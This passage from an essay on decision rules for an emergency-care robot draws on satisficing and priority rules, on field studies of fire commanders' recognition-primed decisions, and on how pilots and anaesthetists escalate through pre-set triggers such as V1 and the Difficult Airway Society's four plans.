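Satisficing further reduces the need for estimates, because the agent only has to judge whether an option is acceptable. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, considered the objection that some acceptable options are better than others. Someone who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In other cases, a result above the standard adds little value. Both conditions can apply to the care robot. It may reach the blanket before it knows whether there is an extinguisher in the hall, and once the patient is safely outside, another ten metres hardly matter.

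The possible loss depends on where the designer sets the standard. In the earlier example with three measures, starting with the blanket had an expected loss of 8.2, starting with the extinguisher 9, and lifting at once 15. If the robot takes the first option with an expected loss of 10 or less, it loses at most 0.8 by not looking for the best one. If the standard is 15, it may lose up to 6.8. To choose a sensible standard, the designer needs some knowledge of the available options. Simon noted that a seller would need almost complete information about future offers to calculate the best acceptance price, and suggested that people start high and adjust.

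Used-car dealers set prices by a simple rule, according to research that Artinger and colleagues describe. They start with a high price, hold it for a fixed period and lower it if the car hasn't sold. Dealers with more competitors nearby wait less time. They appear to fit the waiting period to local conditions without calculating the best sequence of prices.

Satisficing is also vulnerable to lucky errors. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that arises when an agent accepts an option because its estimate clears a threshold. In the earlier example, the measures have a true expected loss of 12 and an error of 4. If the robot accepts a measure only when its estimate is below 10, the accepted estimates average about 7.4, which is even further from the true loss than the lowest of four.

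Try-then-escalate has some protection because the robot checks the result. The check helps less with rare or delayed harms, since a measure can work many times before anyone learns that the estimate for it left out a serious side effect.

### Life before property

A strict priority rule ranks goals instead of weighing them against each other. The agent compares its options on the most important goal and considers the next goal only if the best options tie. "Life before property", taken literally, is a rule of this kind. The designer doesn't have to specify how much property is worth a given risk to life, and the agent can often decide after comparing its options on one goal.

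Ranking and weighing can lead to the same choices. If each goal is either met or missed, and each has more weight than all the lower goals together (say 100, 10 and 1), a weighted sum always agrees with strict priority. They can disagree when an option can serve a goal slightly better or worse. Suppose shutting the kitchen door on the way out would prevent £200,000 of damage to the building but raise the patient's risk of death by one in a million. Under strict priority, the robot leaves the door open, and at that rate it gives up £200 billion of property for each death it prevents.

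No designer can estimate a risk of death to one part in a million. If safety had strict priority, estimation errors would therefore mostly determine the choice among options that are about equally safe.

The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, quoted by Gigerenzer and Brighton, wrote that strict-priority rules "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness". Gigerenzer and Brighton object that Keeney and Raiffa never tested this, and offer take-the-best as a counterexample. But take-the-best is only partly comparable to a rule for ranking goals. It ranks clues to a single fact, and a weak clue may add nothing once a strong one has settled the answer. Each goal matters for its own sake, so a robot that ignores the neighbour's flat may still let it burn down even if it predicts the fire perfectly.

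A common repair is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose the robot has these options, and a difference of less than one percentage point in the risk of death counts as a tie:

| Option | Risk of death | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1.0% | £90,000 |
| Turn off the gas, then leave | 1.8% | £50,000 |
| Lay the blanket, then leave | 2.6% | £10,000 |

Turning off the gas beats leaving at once, because the risks tie and the damage is lower. The blanket beats turning off the gas for the same reason. But leaving at once beats the blanket, because those risks differ by 1.6 points, so the robot's preferences are circular.

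The designer could break the circle by comparing every option with the safest one available. The robot would then turn off the gas. But if a blocked exit ruled out leaving at once, turning off the gas would become the safest option. The blanket would tie with it, and the robot would switch to the blanket even though neither option had changed.

A fixed limit avoids this. The robot discards every option with a risk of death above 2%, then picks the one with the least damage. Whether an option passes doesn't depend on the other options, so the choices can't form a cycle. But the limit is crude. It rules out an option with a 2.1% risk no matter how much that option would save, and the robot needs another rule for fires in which every option exceeds the limit. Small permitted risks can also add up, as in Huemer's objection to thresholds.

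In this example, an agent following the limit turns off the gas. An agent that weighed the two goals would leave at once if it valued preventing a death at more than £5 million. For any lower value it would lay the blanket. It would turn off the gas only at exactly £5 million, when all three options tie. The designer may still prefer the limit, because people who can't agree on a price for a life may be able to agree on a limit of 2%.

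Researchers disagree about how much inconsistency matters. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey that found little or no evidence that inconsistent choices materially harm people in an uncertain world. Brighton (2020) would judge rationality by successful prediction rather than by axioms. During a fire, others would also have few opportunities to exploit the robot's circular preferences. The robot would still lose time switching between measures, but making it stay with one until the trigger would prevent most of that delay.

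### Knowing which rule fits

Gigerenzer and Brighton agree that no rule works everywhere. In one artificial world they built, where the clues were unrelated, take-the-best did worse than a variant that took overlap between clues into account. In another, where every clue was closely tied to the answer, take-the-best did better. Maximisers can fairly object that a designer who doesn't know enough about fires to estimate probabilities may not know enough to pick the right rule either.

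Experience can provide some of this knowledge without a full model, as it seems to have done for the car dealers. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to learn it automatically, without writing the rules by hand. They had a language model write thousands of everyday prediction problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its salt, fat and protein, and trained a neural network on them. Across 15 experiments, the network predicted people's responses better than several established models. But a network that predicts people's responses well may not choose well itself, and a designer would have to check whether the emergencies a language model describes, such as kitchen fires, match real ones.

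For the care robot, the choice depends largely on the records available. With 40 comparable fires, the designer should prefer a few broad estimates and a familiar first action, particularly if the robot can quickly see whether that action has worked. With several hundred fires, a stable type of kitchen and a nearly complete list of outcomes, detailed calculation should work better, provided the designer also corrects for estimates that are too high by chance. Strict priority is safest where goals are either met or missed. Where a small extra risk to one goal could prevent a large loss on another, the designer needs to set either a limit or an exchange rate before the fire.

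## Field studies of emergency commanders

A fire commander with 20 years' service has seen far more fires than the 40 in the designer's records, and has seen how each order affected them. In 1985, Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis to find out how such commanders decide when they have only seconds. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience. The interviews covered 32 challenging incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Three of the 29 were stages of one oil pumping station fire that took a week to contain.

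Each officer first told the story from start to finish. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had known, wanted and considered at each point. They counted a decision point wherever the officer could have acted differently, even if the officer hadn't been aware of a choice. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They ended up with 156 decision points:

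| How the officer chose | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type or case | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Of the 127 matches, 124 were to a general type, such as a house fire in a building with a standard layout. In the other three, the officer recalled a particular event. One officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back.

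The officers took less than a minute to choose at 122 of the 156 points. They compared options at none of the 39 points where the researchers judged that there was a threat to life. Comparing options could also be quick. Excluding the pumping station incident, half of the ten comparisons took less than a minute, because the officers weighed only a few options and decided on one or two considerations. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He chose a ladder rather than the remaining side rails because it was safer.

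Klein and colleagues had expected officers to compare two options at a time, a hypothesis they already considered radical. They asked first about deliberate comparisons and looked for other explanations only when officers reported none. The officers were therefore less likely to be saying what the researchers hoped to hear.

### From recognition to action

The recognition-primed decision model describes what the officers seemed to do instead of comparing:

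1. The commander takes in the cues, the goals and the likely causes, and recognises a type of situation.
2. Recognition brings expectations about what will happen next and a queue of actions, with the most typical one first.
3. The commander considers the first action. If the match is good, the commander simply carries it out. If something looks unusual, the commander imagines carrying it out and looks for problems.
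4. If there is a problem, the commander modifies the action, or rejects it and considers the next one.
5. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reconsiders what type of situation this is.

Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, describe three versions of this process. In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and acts at once. In the second, the commander checks their reading of the situation or the planned action before acting. In the third, the commander considers several actions one at a time, without comparing them side by side.

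One rescue shows the slowest version. A semi-conscious woman had jumped off a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The standard harness fastens at the front, but she was face down. The commander imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. He couldn't think of a simple way to use the strap differently, but less than a minute after he started, he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which his crew could buckle from behind.

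The belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had never considered it, because crews no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools. Comparing his four options wouldn't have helped, since the rope wasn't among them. An agent that maximises expected utility has the same weakness if its list of actions leaves out the best one.

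The queue also starts with the most typical action, which isn't necessarily the mildest. At one house fire, the commander sent a crew inside with a hose. Spraying water through the back windows would have been safer for the crew but would have driven the fire further into the house. He said that people who should know better attacked from the back too often. So the model supports starting with a familiar measure, but not specifically a gentle one.

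### When the expected effect doesn't come

In Klein and colleagues' Case 4, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found flames at the back and directed water at them. The water didn't have the effect he expected, so he backed off and tried again. The room was becoming intensely hot and strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement.

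The officer credited a "sixth sense". The researchers attribute his reaction to cues that didn't fit together as they do in a typical house fire, where a hot fire is noisy and water cools it. When water failed, he took the failure as a sign that he had misjudged the fire, and he left instead of using more water. The calculation for the burning pan similarly lowers the lift's chance of success after the blanket fails.

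Case 21 is the plastics factory fire where the smoke failed to whiten. The officer began to have doubts after about 30 seconds, but responding to the full danger took much longer. A captain on the roof noticed that it felt spongy, and flames shot out of every hole his crew cut. He radioed that he was abandoning that section. The chief in command, who had rarely worked with him, only acknowledged the message. The captain climbed down to repeat it in person, and the chief called for reinforcements 14 minutes after arriving. Escalating to someone with more authority was slow even though both men were at the scene.

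Sometimes new information changed a commander's goal as well as his actions. In Case 7, a fire was climbing the laundry chute of an apartment building, and the commander sent a hose to the second floor to stop it from above. He then found that the fire had passed the third floor and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He pictured how the fire must have spread, called a second alarm and made search and rescue the main goal.

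Officers typically revised their reading of the situation three to five times in an incident, but the researchers classed only three of the 156 decisions as responses to a mismatch between the scene and the familiar pattern. The interviews therefore provide much more evidence that experts recognise situations than that they watch for an expected effect and escalate when it does not appear.

Klein and colleagues also noticed that commanders tend to fight a fire for too long because they are so intent on putting it out. They contrast this with Case 17, in which a restaurant fire threatened a downtown block. The commander gave up the building and moved his crews to the alleys, although a subordinate wanted to keep fighting. The researchers present this as good judgement, but the commander said "We had nothing to do with stopping that fire" and credited a fire wall in the third building that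 caught fire.

Commanders can also escalate late because the next step is embarrassing. During a gas leak, a captain searched for the key to an empty house because he didn't want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". He eventually forced his way in, and later thought he should have done so earlier. The house exploded that night, though nobody was seriously hurt. A written escalation plan could have specified in advance when to stop looking for the key.

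### Two protective goals at one fire

In Case 23, a fire at a chemical plant, the commander had to stop nearby storage tanks from exploding and put out the fire. Water is best for cooling tanks and foam for smothering burning chemicals, but water makes foam useless. A novice might have started with foam or used both together.

The commander cooled the tanks with water first. About half an hour after his unit arrived, he switched to foam, and his crews controlled the fire within 40 minutes. He judged when to switch by whether heat still shimmered above the tanks, whether they were still swollen, how the water sounded as it hit them and how they felt to the touch, which he compared to knowing when food is cooked.

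Pursuing the goals one at a time worked because fighting the fire could be delayed while the tanks cooled. But the plan also caused foam and chemicals to drain into the basement next door, where crews later found a potentially explosive mixture. Some crews had already left and had to return.

At another factory, the commander could not pursue the goals one after the other. The building contained polyurethane, which gives off highly toxic smoke when it burns. A search might have saved somebody inside but would have endangered the crew. It was after midnight and the commander saw no lights or cars, so he decided almost immediately, and with confidence, not to search. A man had been inside and had started the fire with a space heater. He had escaped, and his car was still near the scene. The commander's decision may have been right given what he knew, but he would presumably have been just as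 confident if the man had still been in the building.

### How much the interviews can show

Klein and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. The results rely on memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened at least three years earlier. Case 4 was ten years old, and the study contains two versions of it. In the main text, the crew left before the floor collapsed. In the appendix, the officer stayed behind because he thought a man was missing, and he jumped out of a window as the floor of the next room fell in.

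The researchers also had to infer much of what they counted, including which alternatives had existed and how urgent each decision was. They reread and criticised one another's coding but did not formally test whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. Some counts don't match. One table lists 132 decisions made in under a minute, although the other figures give 122, and the discussion mentions 16 comparisons where the tables have 18. These differences are too small to change the main result.

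The short decision times cover only the choice of an action. They leave out the time an officer spent working out what was happening, which the researchers say was often the most important part. Decisions could therefore have taken longer than the interviews suggest. The researchers found errors of judgement in some incidents, but they didn't score the decisions or compare them with the choices another method would have produced.

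Calderwood, Crandall and Klein later studied the role of experience in *Expert and Novice Fire Ground Command Decisions* (1987), analysing 104 decision points. According to the summary by Taynor and colleagues, commanders compared options at fewer than one in eight of these. Less experienced commanders compared options more and relied less on recognition. When commanders deliberated, it was more often about what was happening than about what to do. This suggests that comparing options becomes rarer with experience, but it doesn't show that experts would do worse if they compared more, because experts also know more about fires.

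Experts do compare options when a problem is unfamiliar. Taynor and colleagues followed 17 commanders managing a large forest fire and examined 110 decision points. The commanders relied mainly on recognition for firefighting decisions. But they usually weighed several options together at the 28% of decision points that involved organisational questions or negotiating with other people.

At the pumping-station fire, a ruptured tank had produced a wall of burning oil over 50 feet high, in bitter cold and with no water supply on the site. The chiefs from nearby small towns had never seen anything like it, and one said "our heads were like stone". They compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, and 9 of the 22 decisions took more than five minutes. Then specialists in such fires arrived and saw almost immediately what to do. Twenty years of fighting house fires was little help with burning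 oil tanks, because recognition depends on experience with the particular kind of emergency.

### Save life or prevent harm

The American officers rarely described being torn between two options, but British commanders did in interviews for Power and Alison's *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*. Power and Alison interviewed 31 police, fire and ambulance commanders with at least 15 years' experience, and asked each of them to describe a difficult decision with serious consequences that would be very hard to reverse.

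The researchers classed saving life as an attack goal and preventing harm as a defence goal. When the two conflicted, commanders repeatedly imagined the harm that could follow from acting and from waiting. Power and Alison call the resulting delay "decision inertia". The commander wants to act and keeps working on the problem, which distinguishes inertia from avoiding a decision. Meanwhile the emergency continues, and as one police commander put it, "by the time you've made a decision about something the circumstances have changed".

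The commanders also worried about what would happen after the emergency, including legal inquiries, criticism from colleagues, public anger and even the overtime bill. An AI agent has no career to protect, but it could still deliberate for too long, as the medical program Protos sometimes did.

Commanders said that experience and a sense of responsibility helped them act. One said he had never been to an incident where he had enough information. The interviews show that inertia can affect experienced commanders, but Power and Alison didn't count how many it had affected, measure how long it lasted or test whether experience reduced it.

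The two sets of interviews conflict less than they seem to. The American sample included many routine decisions within difficult incidents, while the British researchers asked about decisions that were hard to reverse. Several British incidents also involved more than one emergency service. Power and Alison cite an earlier exercise, a simulated plane crash over a city, in which inertia occurred when goals were unclear, several teams were involved and nobody had set a deadline. A trigger would address at least the last of these conditions by setting a deadline.

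### A simulated attack on a station

The same researchers studied the conflict in an exercise described in *Offence or Defence?*. They divided 50 commanders into 13 teams and presented each team with the attack on a train station that Power uses as an example. Each team had to agree early on where to draw the danger zones, and later had to decide whether to send in rescuers without protective gear. Afterwards, each commander listed three main goals.

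About 73% of the ambulance commanders' goals were attack goals, compared with 53% for the fire service and 52% for the police. Yet the commanders tended to disagree that the services' goals were inconsistent. They seem to have assumed that "save life" meant the same thing to everyone. Power recommends replacing the official decision model with one in which each service makes its goals clear to the others.

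Teams with mostly attack goals agreed on the danger zones in a median of 11 minutes, compared with 16 for teams with mostly defence goals. Defence teams were faster to decide whether to send in unprotected rescuers, taking 2 or 3 minutes while attack teams took between 5 and 36. Four of the five defence teams kept the rescuers out, as the protocol required. Three attack teams sent them in and four refused.

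The defence teams may have decided faster because their main goal and the protocol favoured the same choice, leaving them less to weigh up. A strict priority rule could make an AI agent faster for the same reason. But the exercise had no right answer, so a fast decision wasn't necessarily a good one, and keeping rescuers out left casualties without help.

The effect sizes in *Offence or Defence?* imply that its tests counted about 47 individuals separately, although everyone in a team shared the same decision time. Even if each team counts once, the gap on the second decision is unlikely to be due to chance, which would completely separate seven attack teams from five defence teams only about once in 400 trials. A bigger problem is that the commanders listed their goals after the exercise, so a team that had just kept rescuers out may have been more inclined to name protecting them as a goal.

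### Conflict and risk in a survey

Hagemann, Heinemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 340 firefighters in Germany for *Risky Decision Making Due to Goal Conflicts in Firefighting*, a broader but less detailed study. They asked how often firefighters experienced conflicts between protecting themselves and completing the mission, and between acting fast and acting safely. In interviews, one firefighter had described working beneath a vat of molten steel without knowing when it might tip. Another crew had entered a burning building without working radios or an adequate safety team.

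Hagemann and colleagues found that firefighters who reported more goal conflicts also reported more risky decisions. Firefighters who had more and better debriefings reported fewer conflicts, and fewer problems with teamwork seemed to explain the link. All the answers came from a single survey, so the researchers could not establish what caused what, and good teams may simply hold more debriefings.

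The decisions they call risky may also not all have been bad. One of their questions is whether a firefighter makes a "gut decision" between goals, and an expert who relies on recognition could agree with that. Another is whether the firefighter takes personal risks when other people are in danger, and a firefighter who makes a sensible trade-off could agree with that. A link between goal conflict and these answers therefore can't show that fast recognition leads to harm.

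### What people do when they are unsure

Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, analysed 102 accounts of decisions made under uncertainty by Israeli military officers, who face similar problems. When the officers understood a situation poorly, they mostly tried to learn more. When information was missing, they made assumptions, and when they couldn't tell which option was better, they weighed the pros and cons.

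Lipshitz and Strauss used these patterns to propose an order in which people respond to uncertainty. They first try to reduce it and then fill the remaining gaps with assumptions. If several options still look good, they weigh them. They may also prepare for the chance that they are wrong, and as a last resort they suppress their doubts and act. The robot in the burning flat would look at the pan, assume that the oil hadn't spread, weigh the blanket against the lift, and perhaps clear the route to the door in case the blanket failed. The order is a hypothesis based on which responses went with which kinds of uncertainty, and the researchers did not watch officers follow it.

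Urgent goal conflicts often involve several options that look about equally good or bad, so people facing them may compare options more often than the fire interviews suggest, where officers did so at 18 of 156 decision points. Some of those 18 fit this pattern. In one, a commander who had lost the chance to contain a fire had to choose which neighbouring buildings to save. But the officers reported no comparisons at the 39 points where lives were threatened, so people may compare options when they have slightly more time.

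### When to trust an expert's intuition

Even well-trained fire professionals may overlook key information or accept faulty information under pressure, according to *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias* (2022). In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to be reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those links. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where players can't know the next card but can learn the odds.

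People can feel sure of an intuition that has no basis, so confidence isn't one of the conditions. Feedback can mislead them too. Kahneman and Klein mention a physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself by not washing his hands between examinations.

Ordinary fires meet both conditions fairly well. Smoke, heat and sound are linked to what a fire is doing, and a commander often learns within minutes whether an order has worked. Rare conflicts between protective goals are much harder to learn from. Few commanders will face a dilemma like the one at the station twice, and none will find out what the other choice would have led to.

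A robot that had practised on thousands of realistic pan fires could meet the two conditions for judging whether a blanket has worked, but no amount of such practice would give it feedback on how bad a broken hip is compared with a burn.

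## How pilots and clinicians escalate

The fire commanders kept most of their triggers in their heads, and some noticed late that a measure had failed. Airline pilots and anaesthetists write down many of their triggers, rehearse them, and say each one aloud when they reach it.

### A choice settled before the take-off run

A pilot whose engine fails during take-off can protect the people on board either by braking, which may send the aircraft off the end of the runway, or by taking off in a damaged aircraft with less power. A jet may be travelling at 75 metres per second by then, so the crew has no time to weigh the two risks.

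The crew therefore decides before the takeoff run when to stop and when to continue. They work out a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the wind, the temperature, and the length and condition of the runway. If they start braking no later than V1, they can stop on the remaining runway. If an engine fails after V1, they can still take off safely. The pilot who isn't flying calls out "V1" when the aircraft reaches that speed, and from then on the crew continues the takeoff.

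Hesitating for two seconds before braking can use up roughly 285 metres of runway. An aircraft that brakes at 3 metres per second squared from 75 metres per second needs 75² / (2 × 3), or about 940 metres, to stop. If the aircraft gains another 5 metres per second while the crew hesitates, it travels 155 metres in those two seconds and then needs about 1,070 metres to stop.

V1 works as a precomputed policy. The calculation uses distances and climb performance instead of utilities, and during the takeoff run the crew only has to compare the aircraft's speed with V1. The calculation assumes that the aircraft can fly, so a crew may still brake above V1 if it cannot. In 2017 a charter jet at Willow Run airport in Michigan passed V1 and its nose would not come up, because wind had damaged the elevator while the aircraft was parked. The captain recognised that the jet could not fly and braked.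 It ran off the end of the runway, and everyone survived.

### A treatment threshold calculated once

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule that lets a doctor apply expected utility without calculating it for each patient. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H, so it is worth giving when pB > (1 − p)H. This rearranges to:

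Treat if p > H / (H + B)

With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The doctor should treat a patient who has a 10% chance of the disease, even though nine out of ten such patients don't have it. The care robot's one-in-nine threshold for lifting the patient comes from the same formula, with H = 10 and B = 80.

*Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* notes that full decision analysis is often too complicated and slow for clinical practice. Under Pauker and Kassirer's rule, the doctor estimates one probability and compares it with a threshold calculated in advance. An agent could combine expert-style heuristics with expected utility in a similar way, using recognition to estimate the probability and the stored threshold to choose the action.

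*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the rule to cases where the doctor can order a test first. It sets two thresholds for p. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between. If H and B are still 1 and 9, and a test detects 90% of cases, gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients and does harm worth 0.05, testing is best when p is between 3% and 44%.

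The harm of a test includes the harm of waiting for it. As this total harm rises, the range of disease probabilities in which testing is best narrows from both ends, and in this example it vanishes when the harm reaches 0.63. The doctor should then treat at once if the probability of disease is above 10% and otherwise not treat. A test that is normally sensible can therefore be worse than either alternative in an emergency.

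*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds the chance that the treatment fails, which the original threshold also leaves out. In the simplest case, a treatment that works half the time has half the expected benefit, and the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 18%. A bigger difficulty in a crisis is estimating p. Someone who has just failed at a procedure may misjudge the chance that the next attempt will work, a problem anaesthetists have dealt with by counting attempts.

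### Four plans for a blocked airway

Before many operations, an anaesthetist gives drugs that stop the patient breathing and passes a tube through the mouth into the windpipe (intubation). If the tube won't go in and oxygen can't reach the lungs some other way, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. The last resort is to insert a tube through a cut in the front of the neck. The anaesthetist has a reason to delay the cut, since it may injure a patient who didn't need it, but if the delay is too long, the cut may not save the patient.

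The Difficult Airway Society, a British professional body, publishes a sequence of four plans for this emergency. The current edition is *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation in adults* (2025). Twelve members spent three years on it, drawing on 1,241 papers and three rounds of structured expert voting. The limits below come from the Society's training exercises, *DAS 2025 AirDrills* (2026) and *DAS 2025 Interprofessional Simulation Scenario* (2026).

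| Plan | Measure | Limit | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tube through the mouth into the windpipe | Three attempts, plus one by someone more experienced | Say "failed intubation" and go to Plan B |
| B | Supraglottic airway, a device that sits above the vocal cords | Three attempts | Open the neck kit and go to Plan C |
| C | Oxygen through a face mask, using two people | One last effort in the best conditions | Say "cannot intubate, cannot oxygenate" and go to Plan D |
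| D | Tube through a cut in the front of the neck | None | Extend the cut, or change the operator or the size of tube |

The two exercises differ on Plan B, where *AirDrills* allows a fourth attempt. After each attempt at Plan A, the team checks for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the tube is in the windpipe. The limits are maximums, so the anaesthetist can declare that Plan A has failed after a single attempt.

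Plan A comes first because it is what the anaesthetist had intended to do, much as Klein's commanders began with the most typical action. The sequence doesn't run from mild to drastic. The face mask, the gentlest of the four measures, comes third, and only the final step is clearly more drastic than those before it.

The team prepares for that step before deciding to take it. They get the neck kit out while moving to Plan B and open it when Plan B fails. In the *DAS ICU guidelines* flowchart for critically ill patients, the team calls for help and fetches the kit after the first failed attempt at intubation. Opening a kit takes almost no effort, and if the other measures fail, the team can use it sooner, with a better chance of success.

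The team has also decided beforehand how to cut, so nobody has to compare techniques while the patient's oxygen is falling. The Society's *eFONA Action card* (2025) makes a vertical cut of 8 to 10 centimetres the default. The operator may use a quicker horizontal stab only if someone has already located the correct membrane in the neck by touch.

If Plan B or C gets oxygen into the patient, the team stops and thinks. The default is to wake the patient, which is usually possible. The team can also continue with essential surgery, try to intubate through the device, or cut into the neck. People working through a series of escalating measures can forget that they are allowed to stop. *Major complications of airway management in the United Kingdom* (Royal College of Anaesthetists, 2011) reprints part of a Scottish inquiry into such a case. A man with a broken little finger died from a complication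 of his anaesthetic. Three experienced anaesthetists were present, and the sheriff found that none of them had considered waking him.

### Why the fourth attempt is a poor bet

Each failed attempt at intubation makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it is evidence that the patient is hard to intubate. Some anaesthetists think the opposite, that after several failures the next attempt is bound to work. *DAS Interprofessional Simulation Scenario* (Madden, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a scenario for practising Plan A, calls this the gambler's fallacy.

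Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of patients are easy, with a 90% chance of success at each attempt, and 5% are hard, with a 10% chance. The first attempt has an 86% chance of success. After each failure the chance falls, to 64% on the second attempt, 25% on the third and 12% on the fourth, because after three failures the patient is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

The real chances may fall faster, since each attempt can cause bleeding and swelling. These can also block the other routes for oxygen, so a face mask that would have worked earlier may no longer work. But a change of equipment or operator can improve the odds. If a more experienced colleague succeeds with half of the hard patients, the fourth attempt has a 51% chance instead of 12%. This fits well with the Society's rule that the anaesthetist should change something each time and leave the extra attempt to someone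 more skilled.

A maximiser could have derived the same sort of limit by working out when another attempt does more harm than good. The limit uses a count of attempts in place of a probability, which is practical because anyone in the room can check the count.

### What NAP4 found

Before the current plans appeared, the Royal College and the Society ran NAP4, the UK's largest audit of airway emergencies. For a year, 309 hospitals reported airway problems that led to death, brain damage, an emergency airway through the neck, or a new or longer stay in intensive care. The College's page on *NAP4* lists 184 reports, including 38 deaths and 18 other cases of permanent harm. Woodall, Benger and colleagues, in *Airway management complications during anaesthesia*, count 133 reports from anaesthesia, 36 from intensive care and 15 from emergency departments.

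UK hospitals gave about 2.9 million general anaesthetics a year, so the audit recorded roughly one such complication for every 22,000. But the College estimated in its *Executive Summary* that the audit may have found as few as a quarter of the relevant cases, so the true rate could be about one in 5,500.

Expert reviewers considered the care poor in more than a third of the cases and good throughout in only about a fifth. Teams repeatedly retried an intubation technique that had already failed, and this regularly left them unable to ventilate a patient they could still ventilate before. The College's clinical reviews of the NAP4 cases describe at least five patients whom anaesthetists tried to intubate five or more times. One was having minor day surgery. After intubation failed, the patient's heart stopped and a supraglottic device also failed, but the team kept trying to intubate instead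 of cutting into the neck. Sometimes several anaesthetists seem to have taken turns, each making a few attempts.

In another case, a healthy young adult's blood oxygen stayed below 70% (normal is above 95%) for about ten minutes while the team kept trying to force air in. A muscle relaxant finally made ventilation possible, and the patient spent more than two weeks in intensive care. The team had needed to change the conditions for the measure they were already using, and a rule that covered only moving to a more drastic measure would have left that option out.

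NAP4 also covers 58 anaesthetised patients who had an emergency airway attempted through the neck. In a fifth of them, blood oxygen saturation had been below 70% for more than five minutes. In 11 cases, securing the airway took over an hour from the start of the problem. Anaesthetists failed in 16 of the 25 cases where they made the first attempt, mostly because they used narrow tubes pushed in over a needle, a method that often didn't work. Surgical cuts almost always worked, and the Society's action card now specifies a scalpel.

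The same 58 cases include errors in the opposite direction. In just over half, nobody had tried a supraglottic device first, and in some of these patients one worked well afterwards. Those teams had used the most drastic measure too early, or at least out of order. Telling clinicians to escalate sooner could have helped the patients whose teams waited too long but harmed these patients. A fixed sequence addresses both mistakes if people follow it.

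Anaesthetists often hadn't done this. The Society had published guidelines in 2004, well before the audit, and the reviewers complained that people were still ignoring them. More recently, *Airway Safety in the OR and Beyond*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation in the US, still reported missing backup plans, late calls for help and reluctance to wake the patient.

### Landings that crews should have abandoned

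Pilots face a similar problem when landing. Airlines commonly require an approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the runway, or by 500 feet in clear weather. Stable means that the aircraft is lined up with the runway, its wheels and landing flaps are down, and its speed and rate of descent are within set limits. If the approach isn't stable by then, the crew should go around, which means climbing away and starting the approach again.

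Crews break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project on go-arounds. Pilots follow the V1 rule far more readily, and I suspect this is partly because after V1 they carry on with what they were already doing. Under the 1,000-foot rule, a crew that can see the runway has to give up a landing that will probably turn out fine. Each time a crew lands anyway without trouble, it also learns that ignoring the limit is safe.

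A go-around has its own dangers, including loss of control during the climb, so some of the crews that continued the approach may have made the better choice. But a crew has to compare the two risks to continue for this reason, and the accident studies suggest that many crews hardly reconsider their plan.

In *Pressing the Approach*, published by the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA researchers reported on 19 airline accidents. Two of the most common themes were plan continuation bias, the tendency to stick with a plan after conditions have changed, and snowballing workload, in which one problem creates more work and leaves less time to deal with the next. Both affected Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which approached Burbank too high and too fast in 2000. It touched down more than 40 knots above its target speed, ran through a barrier and stopped on a city street. In 1999, American Airlines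 Flight 1420 landed at Little Rock in a thunderstorm and ran off the runway, killing 11 people.

The researchers concluded that almost any experienced crew would have been vulnerable to similar errors if it had known only what the accident crew knew at each moment. If they are right, better pilots alone would not solve the problem. An agent trained to imitate experts could also learn the same persistence, particularly if persistence did no harm on most of the flights in its training examples.

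Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, studied how crews get into this position. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) begins with 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. According to a secondary account, *Continuation Bias*, in almost 75% of these errors the crew continued with the original plan despite signs that they should change it.

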